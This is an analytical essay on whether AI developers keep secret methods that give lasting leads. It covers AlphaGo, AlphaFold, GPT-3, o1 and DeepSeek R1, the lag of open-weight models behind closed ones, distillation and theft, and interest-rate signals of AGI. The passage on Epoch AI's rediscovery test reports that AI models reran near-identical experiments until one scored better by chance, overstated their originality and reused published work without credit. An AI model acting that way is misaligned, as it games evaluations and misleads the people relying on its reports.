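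Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo's first match, but he redid the calculation using Elo ratings. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaGo was rated about 3,200 points above a leading program from 2012. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that was 16 years of progress in 5, or 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware and some more because self-play inflates ratings, which left seven to nine years. In a later edit he gave about ten years as his best guess, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

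A ten-year advance would only just have counted as a jump in AI Impacts' survey of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years in the ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018. The ratings leave out AlphaZero, AlphaGo's 2017 successor, because DeepMind never released it. AlphaZero learned chess in nine hours and then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional program, winning 155 and losing 6.

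Christiano attributed the jump in Go to DeepMind, a large laboratory, entering a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He expected no such jump from a newcomer to an industry that had already invested trillions. Yudkowsky accepted most of these facts, but he said that although companies were spending billions on better software in general, no other team of 15 with Google's hardware was trying to build a system like AlphaGo. He expected AGI to start in the same way, as an odd prototype outside the main business of a rich industry. Hardly anyone made money from Go programs, so the case is good evidence that a rich company can leap ahead in a neglected field, but it can't settle whether the same would happen where customers already pay billions.

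Rivals copied the result quickly. On 28 January 2016, just after DeepMind's paper appeared in *Nature*, an executive at the Chinese internet company Tencent asked an engineer, Liu Yongsheng, whether he could build a Go program. Liu told Synced (2017) that the design of the resulting program, Fine Art, more or less followed the paper. By August, a team of 13 had built a version that beat a professional. By February 2017, it was winning about 90 per cent of its online games against national and world champions. Tencent therefore took about a year to get close to the level of the program that beat Lee. By then, DeepMind had a newer AlphaGo, which had won 60 online games in a row against top professionals.

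Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, wrote that attempts to copy the first AlphaGo "went nowhere" because outsiders could not get enough records of expert games. Tencent's Go program, Fine Art, is a counterexample, but Tencent ran one of China's largest Go sites and so probably had the records that others lacked. The need for expert games disappeared in October 2017, when DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. DeepMind published the algorithms but did not release its code or trained networks.

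Facebook started a reproduction in early 2018, and *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* (Tian and Zitnick, 2018) announced its release on 2 May. According to *ELF OpenGo* (2019), the program won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Volunteers pooled their home computers to build a chess version, which won a major computer tournament in February 2019, 14 months after DeepMind announced AlphaZero. That month *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which overtook Facebook's program after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Nobody could play these programs against DeepMind's, so it isn't clear exactly when outsiders matched DeepMind.

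### AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists had tried for fifty years to predict the shape from the chain. Every two years, research groups compete to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. DeepMind won in 2018 with its first AlphaFold. In November 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored a median of about 92 out of 100, far ahead of every other group and close to the accuracy of many experiments.

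Again, little of what DeepMind used was secret. The known structures were in a public database, and many academics had published on the main ideas. Yudkowsky thought DeepMind's secret was that it alone knew how to combine so many parts into such a complicated system without an example to follow. Such know-how is hard to write down, so rivals may not learn it even from reading every paper.

The field was also short of money and engineers. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who worked on the same problem, complained after the 2018 contest that the large drug companies had let a complete outsider beat them at something that mattered more to them than to Google. At the time, drug companies were spending well over $100 billion a year on research. They could afford to act, so the premise failed in assuming that actors know the payoff and that they act as soon as it is profitable.

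DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2's method at a conference in December 2020. Working from little more than that outline, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, which was nearly as accurate. Both teams published in full on 15 July 2021, and DeepMind released its code. Any laboratory could then use AlphaFold 2, but outsiders did not train an equivalent from scratch until 2022. DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without releasing the code, and several groups built systems of similar accuracy within about six months.

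In 2021 Christiano said he had no idea what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its value was small. Two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, so he clearly underrated its scientific value. But he meant value relative to the cost of research, and drugs take so long to develop that its commercial value is still hard to judge.

### The transformer and the bet on scaling

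In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design that processes all the words of a passage at once and learns which ones are relevant to each other. Anyone could use the design, so the possible secret was that a transformer would keep gaining abilities if it were made much larger and trained on much more text.

OpenAI acted on this idea. Its first GPT model, in 2018, had about 117 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020. OpenAI made its reasons public in January 2020, when its researchers published "scaling laws", formulas for how a model's errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow. A team at the Chinese company Baidu had reported similar regularities in 2017.

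Few people drew the same conclusion, and those who did often couldn't act on it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen as one of the first to foresee the scaling of language models, while living on $12,000 a year. In an essay about GPT-3, Gwern described OpenAI almost in Thiel's terms, as a startup betting that it knew an important secret, that scaling works.

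Rivals had done some scaling of their own. By February 2020 Google had trained a transformer with 11 billion parameters and Microsoft one with 17 billion. But training GPT-3 took nearly ten times as much computing power as training Google's model. That is close to the tenfold gap in Yudkowsky's test of spending on the key path, though the sums were far smaller. Outsiders estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, which Google could easily have afforded.

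The doubt may have arisen partly because small experiments understated the transformer's value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a low standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The researchers estimated that at 2023 computing budgets it would need hundreds of times as much. In the earlier example of a lone believer, a cheap trial was enough to convince outsiders. A cheap trial of the transformer would have shown a useful improvement, but given little idea of how much more valuable it would become.

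In 2021, Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether transformers would make the graphs of AI progress jump. Christiano thought not, because transformers helped with the tasks of the time, but not hugely compared with making models bigger. He added that they arrived before people started testing the tasks where they help a lot. Progress can therefore look smooth on existing tests even when a new method helps a lot with tasks that nobody measures yet.

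Huawei and the Korean company Naver announced models of about GPT-3's size roughly a year after it. In December 2021, DeepMind described a model that did better than GPT-3 on most of the tests the two had in common. Judging by these dates, OpenAI's lead in public systems lasted one to one and a half years. A published fact therefore worked as a secret because most of those who could afford to use it doubted that doing so would be worthwhile. It stopped working as a secret soon after GPT-3 showed that using it was worthwhile.

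AI developers became more secretive once ChatGPT had made the commercial value of language models obvious. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or computing power. More recently, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, has argued that the easy gains from scaling are over. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he dates the age of scaling to 2020–2025 and expects another age of research from 2026. His own company has raised $3 billion while disclosing very little about its work, so its investors are evidently willing to fund the possibility of a secret.

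### o1 and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024 and the full version on 5 December. Before answering, o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, and published graphs showing that o1 did better with more of this training and more time to reason. OpenAI did not disclose the algorithm, the data or the model's size. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

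Much of the background to o1 was public. Google researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. In February 2024, seven months before o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it would later use. But nobody outside OpenAI had shown how much such training could improve a model.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a week before a steep fall in Nvidia's share price. The company published the trained model for anyone to download, with a paper explaining how R1 was made. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave an ordinary language model problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where software could check the answers. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for following a required format, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. On a difficult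 American mathematics competition, R1-Zero's score rose from about 16 to 71 per cent during training. The finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent, and o1 scored 79.2.

The paper also described two failed approaches, including a search through possible steps like AlphaGo's, so other researchers didn't have to try them. DeepSeek did not release its training data or full training code. In September 2025 it put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. Neither figure covers all the earlier research.

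DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI previewed o1, and less than seven weeks after o1's full release. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, announced a reasoning model with similar results on the same day as R1, so R1 was not just a lucky guess. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but said its web data included text written by those models. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so nobody could have copied it by training on o1's output.

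OpenAI's real lead was longer than four months. It had already announced a stronger successor, o3, on 20 December. In November 2023 Reuters had reported on an OpenAI project called Q*, which later reports described as the forerunner of o1. Counting from then, R1 came at least 14 months after OpenAI had promising results. For most of that time, rivals had little reason to choose the idea behind o1 over other published ideas. By releasing o1, OpenAI showed that the idea worked while keeping its method secret, and for companies with the skill and the chips, knowing that it worked was most of what they needed.

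### A few large ideas or many small ones

In all four cases the winner relied heavily on published work. But if most progress came from a few large ideas, rather than the many small ones that Christiano and Shulman expect, whoever found the next large one could pull far ahead.

A 2024 estimate was that better methods had cut the computing power language models needed for the same performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the sources of this gain by removing improvements from a small transformer one at a time. Most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. Their experiments and extrapolations accounted for a total gain of 3,360 times at 2023 budgets. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, or 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. "Chinchilla" scaling contributed another factor of 3.7.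 DeepMind published this correction in 2022 after finding that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. All other improvements together contributed a factor of 2.6.

These factors can be converted into the lead that each idea might have given a company that kept it secret. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, if only one company had had the transformer in 2023, it would have been about four years ahead of rivals who still used LSTMs. The Chinchilla correction would have given a lead of eleven months, and all the smaller improvements together about eight months. Google published the transformer and DeepMind published the Chinchilla correction, so neither company got such a lead.

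The estimate for the transformer is fragile. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. They also admitted that better-tuned LSTMs might have done better, and they ran no experiments on training data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests a different explanation for why the big gains appear only at large scale. Developers may have looked for methods suited to large computers because their computers were growing. If so, good methods for small computers may remain undiscovered because few people have searched for them, and a small group could still make the kind of discovery Byrnes expects.

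Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a different pattern. They trained small models on combinations of public model designs and public text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. They started from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their study leaves out the transformer itself, the largest idea in the other study. They also warned that large models may benefit less from carefully chosen data, and that many design changes were valuable because they made very large training runs possible.

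Better data comes mostly from steady work on collecting, filtering and testing text. That fits Christiano's picture, but such work is also easy to keep private. Small improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9 times from changes whose separate effects would have multiplied to 21.7 times. A company with a dozen private tricks therefore has a smaller advantage than separate tests of each trick suggest.

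Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied private methods in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, comparing 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Some developers consistently got more out of their computing power than others, up to 61 times as much as small developers. Among the best models, however, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The top model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power as the top model at the start, while methods shared across the field improved efficiency by a factor of only 7.5.

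This is good evidence that no company led in those years through private methods alone, but it doesn't show that secrets were unimportant. The study gives each developer one fixed level of skill, so a discovery that a company made partway through the period would fall into the unexplained variation, which was between about a third and a half of the total. The secret behind GPT-3 was that more computing power was worth buying, which was an unusual belief at the time. A study of this kind would attribute OpenAI's lead in 2020 to the computing power, even though that belief was why OpenAI bought it. The situation may also have changed since then. Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

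### What famous cases leave out

People remember AlphaGo and GPT-3 because they were surprising, while a year in which speech recognition improved about as much as expected gets little attention. Four famous advances therefore can't show how often AI makes surprising leaps, though they can show what happens after one.

Hindsight also makes any advance look foreseeable. Yudkowsky predicted that people would be able to find earlier systems that had foreshadowed AGI, however suddenly it arrived. Successful forecasters are just as easy to find afterwards. Yamashita was nearly right about Go and Gwern was right about language models, but nobody has counted the equally confident forecasts that failed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most respected researchers in the field, published a new design called capsule networks in 2017, the same year as the transformer paper. Some people had high hopes for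 it, but developers hardly use it today. An investor reading both papers in 2017 would have had to know which design to back.

Case histories also omit the secrets that companies keep best. Outsiders know how long OpenAI's lead in reasoning lasted because DeepSeek matched it in public. If a laboratory has a method that no rival has found, outsiders may see only an unexplained advantage, or nothing at all. Since the large developers began publishing less in 2023, case histories have become more likely to miss the longest leads.

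In a comment on the 2021 debate, Christiano wrote that he constantly saw things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as papers reporting surprisingly large improvements, but significantly more evidence against it. He wanted to bet on specific developments because otherwise each of them could keep finding his own view confirmed.

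## How far apart AI developers are and how fast knowledge spreads

Regular measurements of many models depend less on hindsight than comparisons based on a few famous advances. Most of these measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On most of them, the best open-weight models are two to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap between the two leading closed developers is smaller, at least in their released models.

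### Open-weight models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when its weights became public. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, but only because nobody had released a better open-weight model in those 29 days.

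The lag at launch shows no clear trend in Raschka's figures. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek R1, 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, released on 1 December 2026. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into an index, put the average lag at three months in October 2025. For the first months of 2026, it found an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

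Open-weight models are further behind on some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model at hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older open-weight models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

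### The leading closed developers

OpenAI and Anthropic have alternated in the lead. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2026 comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led on mathematics but not on software engineering. Both companies released new models in November. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's ranking at its most expensive setting, but that the top models were tied at 62 at a more reasonable setting.

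How close the other American developers are is less clear. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Meta released Muse Wonder in October 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #190* that both had excellent test results, but he didn't yet know whether either model was as good as its results suggested. An earlier essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, described Google DeepMind's models as substantially worse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's at programming and AI research.

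Two companies can tie without knowing the same things. If OpenAI had a private method for mathematics and Anthropic had an equally valuable one for programming, their total scores would look much as they do now. Their different strengths might also come from different priorities rather than secrets. The results are good evidence against a large lead in released products, but only weak evidence about what each company knows.

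### Models that nobody outside can test

All these lags count from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had it for months by then. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

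The measured lag between developers depends on the starting date, as the case of Mythos shows. In April, Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was also strong at this. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) dates GLM-5.3 to August. An open-weight model with this kind of ability therefore arrived about four months after the announcement, but about six months after Anthropic had Mythos.

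In late 2026 the two leading companies disclosed more about their unreleased models. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of the company's models, including an unreleased one from that month. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with similar data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan's charts end with three unreleased models, from August, September and November, as 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

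Since both leaders hold models back, counting those models might not change the gap between them much, but it would lengthen their lead over everyone else. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from an average Chinese lag of seven months and adds its own estimate of two months to account for unreleased models. It does so because there is some evidence that Chinese laboratories release their models quickly.

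Estimates of how fast the leading developers are advancing also depend on whether they count unreleased models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic internally in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz noted that someone who looked only at released models could argue that nothing had changed except for one jump at Mythos. If METR is right, a seven-month lag now represents about as much progress as fourteen months did before.

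### Scores that flatter the followers

Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, or on the questions themselves, which raises its score more than its ability. *How far behind are open models?* checks for this with 17 tests, eight of which have questions that outsiders can't see. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The difference of about four months is longer than the whole lag Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Training towards the tests is the obvious explanation, though the private tests may also cover skills that open-weight models are weaker at.

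The choice of tests can also change the measured trend. When the best models all score close to 100 per cent on a test, followers seem to catch up even if the leaders are still pulling away. A test that no model can do yet shows no gap. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* therefore divides the years since 2022 into eras and compares models on the tests that defined the state of the art at the time.

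### How far followers depend on leaders

A developer that is behind can catch up by copying. The most common method is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A company that distils a rival's model can gain much of its ability without learning how the rival produced it, so the lag between developers can be short even when their secrets are well kept.

ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, of how much copying helps Chinese AI labs catch up. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on how AI ability has risen with computing power in the past, IFP calculated that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It then estimated, from scarce evidence that included DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of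 those months, or half the lead, through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. The remaining lag is close to the seven months that people measure.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less training computation than any earlier model. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, whereas an earlier study had found a factor of about 3 for the initial stage of training between 2012 and 2023. At those higher rates, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could reach the leader's present level in 8 to 12 months. The method relies on outside estimates of each model's training computation, and if the estimates for the leading models are too high, it overstates the followers'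 savings.

### Kaplan's figures

Kaplan gave a reason to distrust those estimates, writing that outsiders have typically overestimated how much computation Anthropic's models needed and that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. One commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* pointed out that "most" does not rule out that the largest models used more.

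These figures weaken one of the better arguments against secrets. Mertens and colleagues found that computing power explained most of the performance of the best models up to March 2025. If the leading models since then needed less computation than outsiders thought, something else made them good, and their developers may not have published it.

Kaplan's data also show at what stage of training some of the gains arose. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures for several OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index:

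| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was by far the best at predicting text but scored lower than o1 and o3. Almost all of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 must have come after pretraining. OpenAI did not publish the method behind this very large algorithmic advance, but DeepSeek R1 matched o1 within months. So even though algorithms drive progress, it doesn't follow that a developer can keep one to itself.

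In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observed that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It then improved a great deal by GPT-6.2, and again in the unreleased November model. Anthropic's November model also had a much lower loss than its predecessors. Outsiders don't know whether larger computers, better data or a new method caused these improvements. But the two rivals seem to have achieved them within months of each other, which would be unlikely if they depended on a discovery only one of them had made. The two companies' losses can't be compared exactly, because loss also depends on the text a developer tests on and on how its models divide text into pieces.

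### What the companies think their secrets are worth

AI developers evidently think they know valuable things their rivals don't. The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic remove any information that was not public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki likewise wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

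Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, went a little further. According to IT之家, he said the company believes it trains models more efficiently than its peers, although it can't see their data. That comes close to claiming that Anthropic has secrets, but by his own account he can't check whether it is more efficient. The redactions are also limited evidence, because a company loses very little by withholding a fact and may do so even when the fact would save a rival only a week.

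A developer may also be ahead in methods because it has more computers to search for them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

Suppose two developers have equally good researchers, but one has 16 times as much computing power for experiments. In this model, its methods improve about 3.5 times as fast. Its rival may know exactly how to look for better methods and still find fewer. If IFP's ratio is roughly right for experiments too, American laboratories should be discovering more than Chinese ones, even if no individual insight is out of anyone's reach. As an example of the gap in computing power, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the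 capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

Some advantages don't depend on secret ideas. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training models continually on feedback from their users. Rivals may all understand the technique, but a company needs millions of users to benefit much from it.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

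Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that secrecy would widen the gaps between AI laboratories. He argued that developers had until recently published their best techniques, so they all used similar methods and newcomers could compete. Because developers were starting to keep the important ideas private, he expected some laboratories to get stuck while others raced ahead, and open models to have a much harder time keeping up.

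He was right that publication would decline. Google published the transformer, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. But the gaps haven't widened as he expected. Llama 3.1, released the month after his prediction, had a lag of 71 days, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, released more than two years later, had a lag of 64 days. AISI found that the gap had narrowed in hacking, where a lead might matter most to governments.

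Two facts fit Aschenbrenner's prediction better. The leading American open-weight model is now about six months behind, far more than Llama 3.1 was. Aschenbrenner also warned that the laboratories' security was so poor that China would easily steal their main discoveries. If followers have kept up by copying and theft, private methods could be worth as much as he thought.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes Americans who suspect that China has a hidden advantage, even though they see Chinese models trailing in test after test. Qian thinks this fear comes mostly from anxiety about losing a race. ChinaTalk accepts that Chinese laboratories have made some famous discoveries, especially in efficiency, but thinks American laboratories have made far more, and that American companies soon benefit from the Chinese discoveries too.

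### Staff, lawsuits and theft

Knowledge often spreads when employees change jobs, as Arrow expected. On 30 June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, sent staff a memo listing the researchers he had hired for a new superintelligence laboratory. One of them, Trapit Bansal, had helped create OpenAI's reasoning models, and the memo credited him with pioneering the kind of reinforcement learning used to train them. Employees can also bring knowledge back to a former employer. In January 2026, several founders of Thinking Machines, a startup created by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI.

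Hiring people who know a method doesn't immediately let a company catch up with the leader. More than a year after Zuckerberg's memo, Mowshowitz was still unsure whether Meta had a frontier model. Meta may have lacked the data, tools and habits that its new hires had relied on at OpenAI. By the time new hires have rebuilt these, the leader will have made further progress.

Companies have gone to court to stop employees from taking confidential files when they leave. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models shortly after he accepted a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the following month. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had described misconduct by former employees but not by OpenAI, though the judge allowed xAI to amend it. It is hard to prove that a rival has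 used a stolen idea when the rival doesn't publish its methods.

Criminal cases show that theft happens, but they come to light slowly. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in 2022, he had copied more than two thousand pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with companies in China. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI caught an employee planting a listening device in October 2026.

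Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October 2026 disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new base model, to better protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches questioned how much the delay meant, because nobody outside the company could check the original schedule. Someone who stole the weights would have the finished model without needing to understand how it was made. The training method would stay useful for longer, because an engineer who took it could also use it to build the next model.

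### Copied answers and published papers

Developers can detect some distillation because it requires a huge number of questions. According to ChinaTalk's summary of Anthropic's disclosures, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Chinese companies had harvested answers from its models in about 16 million exchanges. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these and concentrated on multi-step programming tasks. The summary also describes a September campaign by Alibaba with 151 million exchanges.

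Both leading companies have since made copying harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic said early evidence suggested this had reduced the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI said its own testers now recovered hidden reasoning in less than 1 per cent of attempts, down from 54 per cent.

These defences have gaps. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved dramatically when trained on these reconstructions. When a model writes code, its actions usually remain visible because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's computer. A follower can copy those actions and keep the ones that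 produce working code. Programming is therefore one of the hardest skills to protect, and it is also the most useful skill for AI research.

ChinaTalk prefers to call all this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. A company that is a few months behind can wait to see which techniques work, then buy the same training exercises and data for a fraction of what the leader paid. It doesn't have to steal anything, but it does need someone to follow. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies kept each new model to themselves for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from, and the gap would stay about the same or grow.

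Published research currently comes mostly from China. All four important open-weight releases that Lambert lists for February to August 2026 are from Chinese companies. He distinguishes these models, whose weights are public, from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the data and code. Anyone can study or adapt an open-weight model, and its developers often explain their methods in a paper, as DeepSeek did with R1. But outsiders usually can't reproduce the model exactly without the training data. American companies can read the same papers, so this openness tends to shorten other followers' lags more than it reduces the leaders' advantage.

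### Epoch AI's rediscovery test

A rival that can neither copy nor steal a method has to reinvent it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which AI models tried to do this. Epoch chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It asked two models that had never seen the paper on this technique, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

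Neither model came close to the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, but its technique made training much slower. With equal running time, the part of its method that followed the rules achieved 15 per cent, and the model seems to have taken that part from older published work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports overstated how original their results were.

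The 15 per cent is a share of one technique's benefit, not the probability that a rival would rediscover it. A competing laboratory has many researchers trying different ideas, far more computing power and years to use it. It can also infer from a rival's products that a better method exists, and hire people who know roughly what it is. Even if the comparison were closer, one technique and two AI models would be a very small sample.

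The follow-up tests make it even harder to apply the result to secrets. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training, and Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the full text in a separate trial, but none of them fully matched the original result. Astra came closest, rebuilding part of the published method without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Having the idea was not enough for these models, so the test doesn't show how much of their original failure came from not knowing it.

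## What financial markets show

Financial prices depend on what investors expect, so they might show whether people outside the laboratories see AGI coming. But investors can expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, without knowing which method will lead to it or which company will build it. Government bond prices are useful evidence of whether investors expect it at all, because a huge change in economic growth should affect interest rates no matter which method or company causes it. For the same reason, bond prices reveal almost nothing about the method or the company. Share prices might reveal more about which company investors expect to build it, but they are much harder to interpret.

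### Why AGI should raise interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has less reason to save. If the AI goes well, they will be far richer, and a dollar saved today will matter little. If it kills everyone, their savings will be worthless. People who expect either outcome will save less and borrow more, which should push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

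The simplest version of the theory is a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate, ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they will not live to see it, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. If ρ is 1 per cent and σ is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

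The risk of extinction raises ρ. Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next year. Someone who borrows $10 has an even chance of never repaying it, so borrowing is attractive until the real interest rate reaches 100 per cent. At that rate, she would owe $20 if she survived, or $10 on average.

Chow and his colleagues put probabilities into a fuller version of the formula. They assumed a 15 per cent chance that transformative AI would cause extinction and an 85 per cent chance that it would raise growth to 30 per cent a year. This is how much various forecasts would add to the 30-year real interest rate:

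| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
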